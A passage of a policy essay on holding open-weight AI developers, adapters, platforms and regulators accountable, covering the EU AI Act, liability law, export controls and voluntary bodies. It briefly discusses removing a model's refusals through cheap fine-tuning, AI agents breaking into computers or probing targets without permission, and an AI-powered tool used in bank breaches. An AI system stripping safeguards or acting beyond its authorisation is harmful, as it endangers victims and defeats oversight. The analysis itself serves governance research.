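Payment companies were effective against Civitai, but they have been poor judges of which businesses to refuse. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reports that in 2023 Stripe was processing payments for Civitai while refusing to serve people in the adult industry. Stripe later cut off WishTender, a gift-list service popular with sex workers, even though it did not allow nudity, according to 404 Media. A company that wants to protect its reputation has little reason to distinguish carefully between images made without consent and lawful work that embarrasses it.

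Broad bans also remove models that deserve protection. The models Civitai deleted included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might have wanted for satire. A platform that removes a model should at least give the uploader a reason and an appeal to someone who did not make the decision. In urgent cases, it can remove the file first and hear the appeal afterwards. If it keeps a copy, it can undo a mistaken removal.

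The platforms have interests of their own. In 2023, Civitai let users offer rewards for new models, including models of specific people, and at least one request concerned a private person, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that when an artist objected to models imitating his work, the company kept the models online and announced a contest.

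In September 2026 the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder and to competitors' chips. Nvidia profits when more people run models, so it has a reason to keep the platform popular and perhaps to be cautious about removing models. A scandal could make it more willing to remove them.

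Payment companies and owners count as forums by Bovens's standard, because they can demand an explanation from a platform and impose consequences. The women depicted in the models cannot compel either group to question a platform. Journalists can ask questions themselves, but Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about the copied models. If platforms regularly published figures on complaints, removals and appeals, outsiders could check them, but they would still need someone who could compel platforms to answer their questions.

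### Where the controls stop in the pension case

In the pension case, the hosting platform can delete the derivative, ban the adapter's account and block exact copies. None of this affects the small company, which already has the weights.

The small company has the most useful powers. It could verify its customers, keep logs for a limited time and flag anyone who writes hundreds of letters in the name of a pension office. It does none of these things, and a company that markets its model as never refusing requests may not want to. The compute provider that rents it the servers can't see the letters, but it knows who pays for the servers and can cut the company off after a complaint. The customer would then have to find another service, and the police could question the company.

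If the customer downloads a small model and runs it at home, the hosting platform is the last company to deal with him. It may have a record of his download, among thousands of others for the same file. If he got the file from a friend, there is no record, and no platform or provider can stop the next letter.

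## Legal duties, liability and public regulators

Without legal duties, accountability mechanisms depend on goodwill or commercial pressure. Hugging Face, for example, could leave 404 Media's questions about copied models unanswered without legal penalty. The law can require answers and penalize developers who don't give them, as when the European Commission sends a developer formal questions about a general-purpose AI model and can fine it for not responding.

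A legal duty set in advance, such as to test a model or summarise its training data, lets a regulator act before anyone is hurt. Liability applies after the harm, when a victim sues for compensation and has to show who caused the loss. With open weights, whoever adapted the model may be unidentified, the developer may be abroad, and it may be impossible to prove that a particular model caused the harm.

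### The European exemption for open-source models

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that places it on the European market under its own name, including by offering it for download. The European Commission's *General FAQ* generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video.

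The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a model provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider is exempt from both documentation duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. An exempt provider must still have a copyright policy, publish the summary and cooperate with the Commission.

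The Commission reads "free and open-source" strictly. The licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer can't charge for it. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences for some Chinese models require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that adds such a term probably loses the open-source exemption.

The exemption also ends when a model has *systemic risk*, which roughly means that it is as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less. *Recital 104* states that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to exempt such a model from the rules. This makes sense because publishing the weights doesn't make a dangerous model safer, even though it supplies some of the information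 that the paperwork would contain.

Providers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The last two duties fit open weights badly, because theft no longer matters once the weights are released, and a developer can report only the incidents it hears about, which will be very few for private copies.

The 10^25 threshold is also hard for outsiders to check. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, for a model that uses all its parameters on every token. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but only the developer knows for certain how many tokens it used. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several civil society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute.

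### When an adapter becomes a provider

A developer who adapts a model takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Even then, the Commission asks the developer to document only the change and the new training data.

By the formula above, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so someone who adapts the model would become a provider at 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Further training on 10 million tokens of compliant answers could plausibly remove the model's refusals, and it would take about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or one 500,000th of that threshold.

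If an adapter can't be expected to know or estimate the original compute, a substitute threshold applies. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that this is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Ordinary adapters won't use nearly that much compute either.

The rule sensibly exempts a firm that trains a model on Welsh legal letters. But compute is a poor way to identify those who adapt models dangerously, because removing safeguards takes less compute than most other changes to a model. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

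A developer outside the EU may be covered by the Act even if it doesn't sell in Europe itself. It might supply a model to another company outside the EU, which builds the model into a product and sells the product in Europe. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the original developer generally counts as the model's provider, unless it has clearly excluded such use. If it has, the company selling the product becomes the provider, so the Commission can at least regulate a company that does business in Europe.

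### The Commission's powers and its record so far

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access to a model for testing, and to require a provider to reduce the model's risks. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the limit for any company with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider for incomplete or misleading answers as well as for not answering, which is an advance on model cards, where a developer can leave out whatever it likes.

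*Article 93* also lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman mentioned this power in September, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. A recall can't retrieve downloaded copies, so the power is more useful in the first hours after an open-weight release than in the following year.

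The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that there were more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission has not published the full list. Some of the unnamed recipients may well publish open weights.

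The publicly known follow-up concerns safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, not published weights. By early December, the Commission had not publicly named any developer as the target of an action over an open-weight model.

This silence is weak evidence about how the Act will work, because the AI Office's enforcement powers are only four months old. The Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its powers if those fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Staffing also limits enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

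Outsiders can now prompt the Commission to ask questions. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes a complaints tool open to any person or organisation and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Companies that build on somebody else's model have a separate channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The defrauded pensioners could therefore complain to the Commission, which can compel the developer to answer. But the complaint would have to concern a breach of the Act, and it wouldn't get their money back.

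### Defective products from 9 December 2026

Liability law governs compensation for harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care.

Suppose a company builds a medical advice app on an open-weight model, and the app tells a man having a heart attack to lie down and rest. He could sue the company without proving it was careless, but he would still have to show that the app was defective and that the defect harmed him.

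Whether he can also sue the model's developer depends partly on why the developer published it. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its maker develops or supplies it non-commercially. A university that released the model purely for research is therefore not liable, but the app company is liable for defects in the model it built in. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a developer like Alibaba. Under the directive, a company can supply a product free of charge in the course of business, and Alibaba also sells cloud services, so a court could reasonably find that its releases are commercial. A model whose licence restricts use might also not count as free and open-source software under the directive.

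Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. This could make a company that commercially adapts a model liable for a fault it introduced. An anonymous hobbyist who uploads a modified model for free would be much harder to sue successfully.

When a manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. This works well for goods like toasters, but a model downloaded directly from a foreign developer's page may have no importer in the ordinary sense. The practical defendant will therefore usually be the European company that built a product with the model.

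The pensioners gain very little from the directive, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss. They would have to rely on ordinary national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

### Proving that the model caused the harm

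The Product Liability Directive makes proof easier for the people it covers. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that they are likely.

In an ordinary negligence claim, a court typically asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the pension case, the fraud would probably have gone ahead without the developer's release, because several other published models could have written the same letters. That gives the developer a good argument, and every developer of a comparable model could truthfully make it too. The availability of comparable models therefore makes a developer hard to sue, as well as lowering the marginal risk of its release.

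A developer can also argue that the fraudster's crime, not its release of the model, was the real cause. That argument is weaker if the developer foresaw this kind of fraud and ignored a cheap precaution, but the pensioners would need internal records to show that. They would also need evidence that this model wrote the letters, but the small company kept no logs.

The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, using an open-source Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A bank could seek compensation from the attacker, the tool's makers or DeepSeek. To succeed against DeepSeek, it would probably have to prove that the attack needed that model and that publishing it was unreasonable. This is much harder than identifying the software,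 partly because a tool of this kind may work with other models.

### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report on each new model before deploying it. All developers of such models, regardless of revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from developers above the revenue threshold.

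SB 53 counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment, so publishing weights doesn't exempt a developer. Huxiu adds that the law counts retraining towards the compute total, but its main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and the pension fraud is far too small to count as one.

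New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers. The version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December 2025 requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary federal safety review for advanced models that apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies. MacCarthy notes that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 as a hosted model but plans to release the weights of version 1.2, which would exclude that version from the review even though it is the kind of advanced model the review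 was meant to cover.

A review could use worst-case tests instead of relying on refusals. The usual defence of the exclusion, that adapters can remove any safeguards a review might require, is therefore a poor reason to skip the review.

The federal government had not banned Chinese open-weight models by October 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of technical defences, bans on government purchasing and support for American competitors. A purchasing ban is fairly easy to enforce because the government only has to control its own agencies, but it leaves private companies free to use the same models.

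### Why export controls reach chips better than files

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign buyers. They work best when few sellers supply something that buyers can't easily get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. They are less suited to model weights that anyone can download, and American export rules generally don't cover published software and technology.

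*The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 US rule to directly control the weights of certain closed models. The rule excluded published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its hosted models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. This stopped foreign access, though it also cut off Americans. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have disabled the copies that people had already downloaded.

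The department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies, has a similar limit. Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, is on the list and has continued to publish models. The listing makes it harder for Americans to supply Zhipu, but it doesn't prevent them from downloading the models Zhipu releases.

In November 2026 the department went further with a rule that restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rules also limit remote access to advanced chips and servers (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). This closes a gap, since developers can train models on chips they don't own. The Information's *Chinese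 AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reports that Chinese developers are now under severe pressure from the government and their American rivals.

Such pressure may delay the next open-weight model, but it can't affect copies of models already released. It also may not count as accountability, because the chip rule applies to careful and careless developers alike. A Chinese company can't regain access to chips by showing how well it tested its model.

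### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment's protection of free speech may limit how far American governments can restrict publication. In the leading precedent, from the 1990s, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley doctoral student, share an encryption algorithm he had written. According to Lawfare, a district court held that both his academic paper and his source code were speech, which made the restriction an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, a requirement to get permission before speaking.

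Lawyers disagree about whether the precedent covers weights. The court in Bernstein's case relied partly on the fact that people can read source code and programmers can use it to explain ideas to one another. Hardly anyone can read a model's billions of weights this way. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. A different article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expression and so have a strong claim to the fullest protection.

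Even if weights are speech, a government may be able to restrict them for what they do. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. A rule about models that can build cyberattacks could be justified in a similar way. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the First Amendment objection to an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047, quite weak.

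Courts are most suspicious of rules that require an official to approve publication in advance, and Mark and Scher expect a restriction on open release to count as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, treats the status of weights as unsettled but prudently recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. In 1965, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, allow prompt access to a judge and bear the burden of proof. A regulator of models could accept similar conditions without losing much.

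Laws that require developers to disclose information raise a different problem, because the Constitution also limits the government's power to compel speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state disclosure rules may be vulnerable, with California an early test. Even laws that leave developers free to publish can therefore be challenged. Prosecuting someone for using a model to commit fraud raises none of these problems.

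### China's regulators and China's developers

Chinese authorities can question the country's many open-weight developers directly. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services cover open and closed models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) finds that they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China, which do not include a downloaded copy that someone runs abroad.

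China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is guidance rather than a statute. Such guidance can influence what developers do, especially if they expect the government to turn it into rules. But it does not by itself give victims grounds to sue or regulators new penalties to impose.

In the one reported investigation of Chinese open-weight developers, China's internet regulator is looking into DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). This shows that the regulator is willing to investigate prominent developers, but not that it would do so because a published model had helped someone commit a crime in another country.

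### Offences aimed at derivatives

Some laws ban certain derivatives of a model instead of regulating its developer. The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing legislation criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition of a tool includes information in electronic form, so it can cover a small add-on file as well as a complete model.

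A prosecutor doesn't have to trace an image to the file or show that the file harmed a particular child. Anyone caught with the file can be charged, even if police don't know who adapted the model. Police who find the file on someone's computer have a case against that person, and perhaps a lead to whoever supplied it. The offence doesn't apply to the developer of the general image model, unless the developer made that model for this purpose.

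Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content depicting people without their consent, as Gao describes. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices. But the ban applies to AI systems, and an add-on file that does nothing until someone loads it into an image program may not count as one.

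This approach suits files with one obvious purpose, but a derivative that writes persuasive letters has many legitimate uses. Under English law, it is an offence to make or supply a program knowing that it is designed for fraud, or intending it for fraud. The person who adapted the model in the pension case could reply that they had only removed the refusals, perhaps because they found them annoying. Unless they had advertised the model to fraudsters, a prosecutor would struggle to prove knowledge or intent.

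### Missing defendants and missing proof

The main rules cope very differently with the adapter who can't be found, the developer abroad and the missing proof of causation:

| Rule | Unidentified adapter | Developer abroad | Proof of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Almost always below the compute threshold, and nobody to fine | Covered if the model is on the EU market, but a fine may be hard to collect | Not required |
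| EU Product Liability Directive | Little help, unless a company built the derivative into a product | An importer or representative may be liable instead | Required, but courts can presume it; financial loss alone is excluded |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered, because the main duties fall on large developers | Covered in principle; penalties may be hard to collect | Not required for a breach of the reporting duties |
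| US chip export controls | No effect | Can slow the next model | Not required |
| UK image-generator offence | Anyone found with the file can be prosecuted | Reaches suppliers and possessors in the UK more easily | Not required |

The main advantage of duties set in advance over liability is that they avoid the problem of causation. A regulator can fine a developer for releasing an untested model or giving a false answer without having to find a victim. But these duties fall almost entirely on large, named developers, who were already the easiest parties in the chain to find.

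Whether the European Commission can collect a fine from a developer abroad depends on what the developer stands to lose in Europe. A Chinese company with European customers, staff or bank accounts has good reason to answer the Commission's questions. A company that only posts model files online has much less reason to, and the Commission can put pressure on it mainly through the platforms, cloud companies and product makers that do business in Europe.

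## Voluntary governance bodies and shared standards

Voluntary bodies have no legal powers, so they have to offer companies something useful, such as a shared standard or early warning of an attack, and withhold it from those that break the rules. For example, a Chinese developer with no customers in Europe can ignore most of the European Commission's requests, but it may still want access to a shared standard so that its models work with other companies' software.

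### Four powers

The sociologist Talcott Parsons listed what any lasting social system has to do, and *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) applies his list to societies of AI agents. A simplified version also works for associations of companies, in which a governance body has the power to make rules, settle disputes, admit or exclude members, and command resources such as money and staff.

A *standards group* makes rules that anyone may adopt, but has little power over people who don't. A *foundation* that owns a project controls its name and budget, and the people it recognises decide which changes enter the official version. An *industry alliance* pools its members' money and engineers, and chooses whom to admit. An *advisory forum* brings together companies, researchers and campaigners, and publishes non-binding advice.

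Settling disputes matters most for accountability, because a body that can't hear complaints against its members is not a forum in Bovens's sense, however good its rules are.

| Body | Who pays | Who votes | What it has issued | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Initiative (standards group) | Sponsors, donors and individual members | A board, partly chosen through members' elections | Definitions of open-source software and open-source AI; a list of approved licences | Refusing to approve a licence |
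| Linux Foundation's AI projects (foundations) | Member companies, in tiers | Usually boards on which the largest payers have the most seats; contributors decide technical questions | Shared software, file formats and protocols | Loss of a role in the project or of the right to use its name |
| Partnership on AI (advisory forum) | Companies and charitable foundations | A board drawn from companies and non-profits | Guidance on releasing and adapting models | Ending a partnership |
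| Frontier Model Forum (industry alliance) | Member firms | A board of member firms' representatives | An agreement to share information about risks | Refusing or ending membership |
| Open Secure AI Alliance (industry alliance) | Not stated on its website | Not stated on its website | A draft scheme for reporting incidents; shared security tools | None stated |

There is no well-known case of any of these bodies punishing a member over a published model. They may have done so privately, but a punishment that nobody hears about does little to deter anyone else.

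The Open Source Initiative tried to register "open source" as a trademark in 1999 and failed, so it can't sue a company that misuses the phrase. When Meta described Llama 2 as open source in 2023, the Initiative objected publicly, but Meta kept using the term. The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020, complaining that it had not seen the Partnership change the attitudes of its corporate members.

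The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has the clearest membership requirements. The Forum's *Membership* requires a company to publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. The company must also be able to develop or deploy frontier models, which the Forum's *Our mission* defines as models that outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

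The best open-weight models are less than a year behind hosted ones, so Z.ai and Moonshot would probably meet the Frontier Model Forum's capability requirement for membership. They would have more trouble showing that a safety review could stop a release. They would also be joining a body whose board represents their competitors. In 2024 the Forum promised a global advisory board with leaders from across the field, but its current description of its governance doesn't include one.

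The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement among the Forum's members to share information with one another about model weaknesses, threats from attackers, and dangerous capabilities. This could help a member that develops open-weight models find a fault before release. After release, a warning would be most useful to people running copies of the model, but they are not members.

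### An alliance and its draft rule

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, shortly after the break-in at Hugging Face, arguing that defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves. *Open Secure AI Alliance*, by noze, a software firm that supports the cause and sells a related product, points out that the alliance launched without named leaders, a detailed governance structure or a timetable. Reports of the number of founders ranged from 27 to more than 40.

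The Open Secure AI Alliance had over 120 members by 4 August, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. It moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, had found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the group, and wondered why Nvidia hadn't started it at the Linux Foundation.

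The Alliance has proposed one rule so far, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Members would have to report any case in which an AI system broke into somebody else's computers, exposed confidential information, or went on probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report some near misses and keep the relevant prompts, permissions and records of what the system did. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the timetable:

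- Members tell affected organisations as soon as possible.
- They send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary account of the facts within 30 days, where appropriate.
- They report on repairs within 90 days.

SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. Pilots have a good reason to use NASA's system because the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. SAFE has no formal protection of this kind, Axios notes, so a company that discloses a break-in may make it easier for others to sue it.

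The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the group's purpose as shared learning rather than blame or enforcement. This approach may well lead to franker reports, but it would meet only part of Bovens's definition of accountability, because members would explain themselves without facing consequences.

SAFE would not help the defrauded pensioners, because the fraudster used his model to write letters, not to break into computers. The small company that sold him access would also be unlikely to volunteer for a scheme that requires evidence it chose not to keep.

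### A self-regulator without a law behind it

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not part of the Alliance at its launch and are planning their own body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for pre-release model testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

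The companies' template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA can fine its members and bar them from the industry, but its authority comes from the law, which requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong and has a federal commission supervise FINRA. Stan reports that the AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. Without compulsory membership, a company that disliked a ruling could resign and go on publishing models.

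### What fisheries and forests suggest

Some groups govern themselves with little help from the state. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems managed by their users, and identified eight principles common to those that lasted. Two of the principles concern enforcement. The monitors are users or answer to the users, and penalties start small and increase with the seriousness and repetition of the offence. In the Japanese villages she describes, patrols who caught someone taking from the common land might settle for cash and saké, while a persistent offender risked being shunned by the whole village.

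A light first penalty keeps people who made an honest mistake in the group. Hosting platforms could easily copy this with a warning, then a temporary upload ban, then removal. But escalating penalties requires a record of each person's violations, and someone who adapts models can avoid the harsher penalties by opening a new account each time.

Model weights also differ from fish stocks in that any number of people can use them without leaving less for others. *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (Linåker and Runeson, 2022) applied Ostrom's principles to three data-sharing projects, on roads, research equipment and job advertisements, and compared them with earlier studies of Wikipedia and Drupal. The data projects' rules mostly encouraged people to contribute and did little to police use. The labour needed to maintain the data was the resource that could run out.

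Harm from open weights also tends to fall on outsiders, so a model's users have little reason to watch for misuse unless they fear that one disaster will lead governments to restrict every open model. A fraudster who uses a published model takes nothing from its other users, whereas a fisherman who takes too much leaves less for his neighbours, which gives them a reason to watch him.

### How open-source projects came to govern themselves

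Most open-source projects begin under the sole control of their founder, and some later hand power to their contributors. The Debian operating system began moving to annual elections in 1997. The Python programming language adopted an elected board after decades under one leader, while Linux's founder is still in charge.

*Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares the first and latest versions of governance documents from 637 GitHub projects. The later versions named more roles and actions, and spread their rules more evenly among them. The paper measures evenness with entropy, which is zero if every rule concerns the same role and two bits if the rules are split equally among four roles. Projects mostly added and refined responsibilities, without adopting a stricter tone.

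This evidence covers what projects write down and doesn't show whether anyone follows it. Projects that publish a governance document are also likely to be better organised than those that don't.

Open-source communities can also punish people. In 2021 a senior Linux maintainer barred the University of Minnesota from contributing after researchers there submitted deliberately flawed code as an experiment. Volunteers rechecked more than 400 of the university's earlier changes, and the researchers apologised within days. The ban worked because the researchers wanted Linux to accept their university's code. Someone who removes a model's refusals wants nothing more from its developer, so he loses nothing if the developer shuns him.

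### Money and repairs after Heartbleed

When researchers found Heartbleed in 2014, OpenSSL protected much of the web's traffic but received only about $2,000 a year in donations. Thirteen technology companies then each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, at least $3.9 million in total, to a Linux Foundation fund for neglected projects. The fund paid for full-time work on OpenSSL.

James Walden's 2020 study of OpenSSL found that monthly code changes had tripled by the end of 2016, and that developers had identified and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. A before-and-after study of one project can't separate the effect of the funding from that of the sudden attention. Still, OpenSSL was in far better condition than before, and no government had required the funding.

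The money that followed Heartbleed went to projects that companies had noticed. Ten years later, xz still depended on one overworked volunteer, which helped an attacker become a trusted maintainer.

Funding has continued, with $12.5 million for open-source security from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others in March 2026, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). In June the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a shared team that gives maintainers a single contact for reports of flaws and maintains important packages that have no other maintainer. AI models now find flaws faster than people can repair them. Varun Badhwar, who runs Endor Labs, a security company that sells help with this problem, told the Linux Foundation that maintainers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of open-source flaws confirmed in recent months.

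### Where weights differ from software

Model weights are even harder to repair. A few lines of code fixed Heartbleed by checking whether a message was as long as its sender claimed, and anybody could copy them into their own version of OpenSSL. To fix a model that gives dangerous medical advice, the developer has to train it further. This changes a great many weights and may alter the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, so the whole model needs testing again.

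Corrections also spread less easily to derivatives. Someone who has adapted a model can subtract the developer's old weights from the corrected ones and add the difference to the derivative. This sometimes works, but only if the two models still have the same structure, and they can't tell how the result will behave without testing it. Downloaded weights, unlike much software, don't update automatically.

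The largest difference between open-source software and open-weight models is who does the work. Thousands of programmers can each improve a part of Linux because the parts are separate. A large model usually comes from a training run on one company's computers, and outsiders can't send in a correction for the company to merge. Rare exceptions include BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built together on a French public supercomputer and released in 2022. Python's contributors could demand an elected board because the language depended on their work. People who build on Alibaba's Qwen models have no such leverage over the company, though they can decline to use the next version.

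Flaw reporting is also less orderly for AI models than for software. According to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, many people who find a way round a model's safeguards post it on social media, and reporting a flaw to one developer does not speed up reporting it to another. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a standard report form, legal protection for honest researchers and a central organisation to pass reports on.

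Those measures would help, but flaws in open-weight models are harder to disclose safely. Researchers who find a flaw in software normally keep it secret until a fix is ready and users have had time to install it. Many users of a published model may never install a fix. Publishing the flaw shows attackers how to exploit it, but keeping it secret leaves hospitals and other deployers unaware that they need extra safeguards.

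The comparison with software works best for the programs and file formats used with the weights. Some older model formats allowed a malicious file to run a hidden program when opened. Hugging Face's Safetensors format prevents this, and the company has offered it to the Linux Foundation's PyTorch Foundation, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*. Improving shared software in this way protects people whichever model they use.

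### Speed, reach and independence

Voluntary bodies can move quickly. The Alliance published its draft of SAFE eight days after launching, whereas the European Union could not fine developers of general-purpose models until more than five years after proposing the AI Act. A month later, however, SAFE was still a draft and bound nobody. Staff of Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike, who deal with break-ins directly, contributed relevant expertise to the draft.

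The evidence is mixed on whether voluntary bodies can attract members across borders. Nvidia's list of partners in the Alliance includes Mistral from France, NAVER from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. It does not include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, so the scheme would miss the developers of many of the most widely used open-weight models. Chinese companies are willing to join some international bodies. Ant Group, for example, recently became a Gold member of the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), a Linux Foundation body with 305 members that works on shared standards for AI agents. However, every member has a commercial interest in compatibility, and less of one in having to report its own failures. Z.ai's work on a risk framework with Concordia AI suggests that at least one Chinese developer would also discuss safety standards.

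Critics object that voluntary bodies are funded by the companies they govern. Nvidia, which profits when more people run models, used the Alliance's founding announcement to urge policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The move to the Linux Foundation reduces Nvidia's control, but the Alliance still depends on companies for its tools and expertise. A voluntary body could pay and assign auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment, but members would have to accept auditors they hadn't chosen, and the companies with the most to hide could stay out.

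Voluntary bodies also have no direct authority over non-members, including fraudsters and people who adapt models under pseudonyms. They can sometimes reach these people through a member whose services they need. Hugging Face, which helped draft SAFE, could require anyone who uploads a model to follow a shared standard. The standard would then apply to non-members too, at least until they moved to another site.

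## Reputation as a sanction

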